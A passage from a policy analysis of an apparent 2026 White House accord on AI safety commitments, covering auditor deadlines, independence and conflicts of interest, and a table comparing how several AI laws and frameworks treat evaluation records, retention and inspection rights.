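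The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories announced no way to enforce it.

In early December, each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

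The deadline for hiring auditors thus falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will check against. This need not be a problem if the auditors first help make the standards checkable. But Zhao and colleagues require an auditor to know the policy, the records and the decision rule before reaching a verdict. Otherwise, a company could write its standards to fit what it already knows the auditor will find.

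The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. Outsiders therefore could not check a company's test records against the framework's criteria.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a large gap because it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from the minimum qualifications and accreditation that the article recommends. The criticism is still sound because the accord's four layers leave these points open. The accord also sets no minimum level of assurance, such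 as AAL-1.

Desai gives the example of a firm that audits controls it helped a company design. A similar conflict can arise in an attack test if the auditor supplied the attacker or the judge prompt. Such an auditor might check the count of successes correctly but be slow to notice that the judge missed half of them.

Better rules on auditors would not settle what auditors should measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. This is a good reason for lawmakers not to prescribe a particular attack or judge, but a weaker reason not to require complete logs, because a later auditor can apply a better judge to a complete transcript.

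### Legal force, records and access

| Instrument | Legal force | Evaluation records it names | Retention | Who may inspect | Adaptive tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network guide | Voluntary | Full task and judge logs, versions, settings, discarded configurations | No period given | Nobody named | Red-team and agent tests out of scope |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Settings, scoring and code versions for benchmarks | No binding period | No right of inspection | Probably some benchmarks with adaptive parts |
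| Audit cards | Research proposal | Context of the audit, including access, selection and pay | No binding period | Readers of the card | Yes, but without special entries for attacks |
| ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 | Drafts | None; they concern logs of systems in operation | At least six months for high-risk systems, under the AI Act | Authorities, under the AI Act | Not their subject |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Binding from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | None; they concern logs of systems in use | At least six months | Authorities, on request | Only where a tester attacks a system in use |
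| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Binding from the same dates | Testing procedures; dated and signed test logs and reports | Ten years | Authorities, on request | Yes, if the provider relies on them |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Documentation of adversarial testing | None in the article | AI Office and experts it appoints | Yes |
| EU code, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance | Methods, scoring, results and at least five random samples per evaluation | Ten years for descriptions and results | AI Office | Yes |
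| California SB 53 | Binding | Summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | Five years for redacted information | The public, for the redacted version | Not singled out |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding | Results of annual audits; summaries of risk assessments | Set by the law for audit results | An independent auditor | Depends on the developer's framework |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None | None | An auditor the company hires | Not mentioned |
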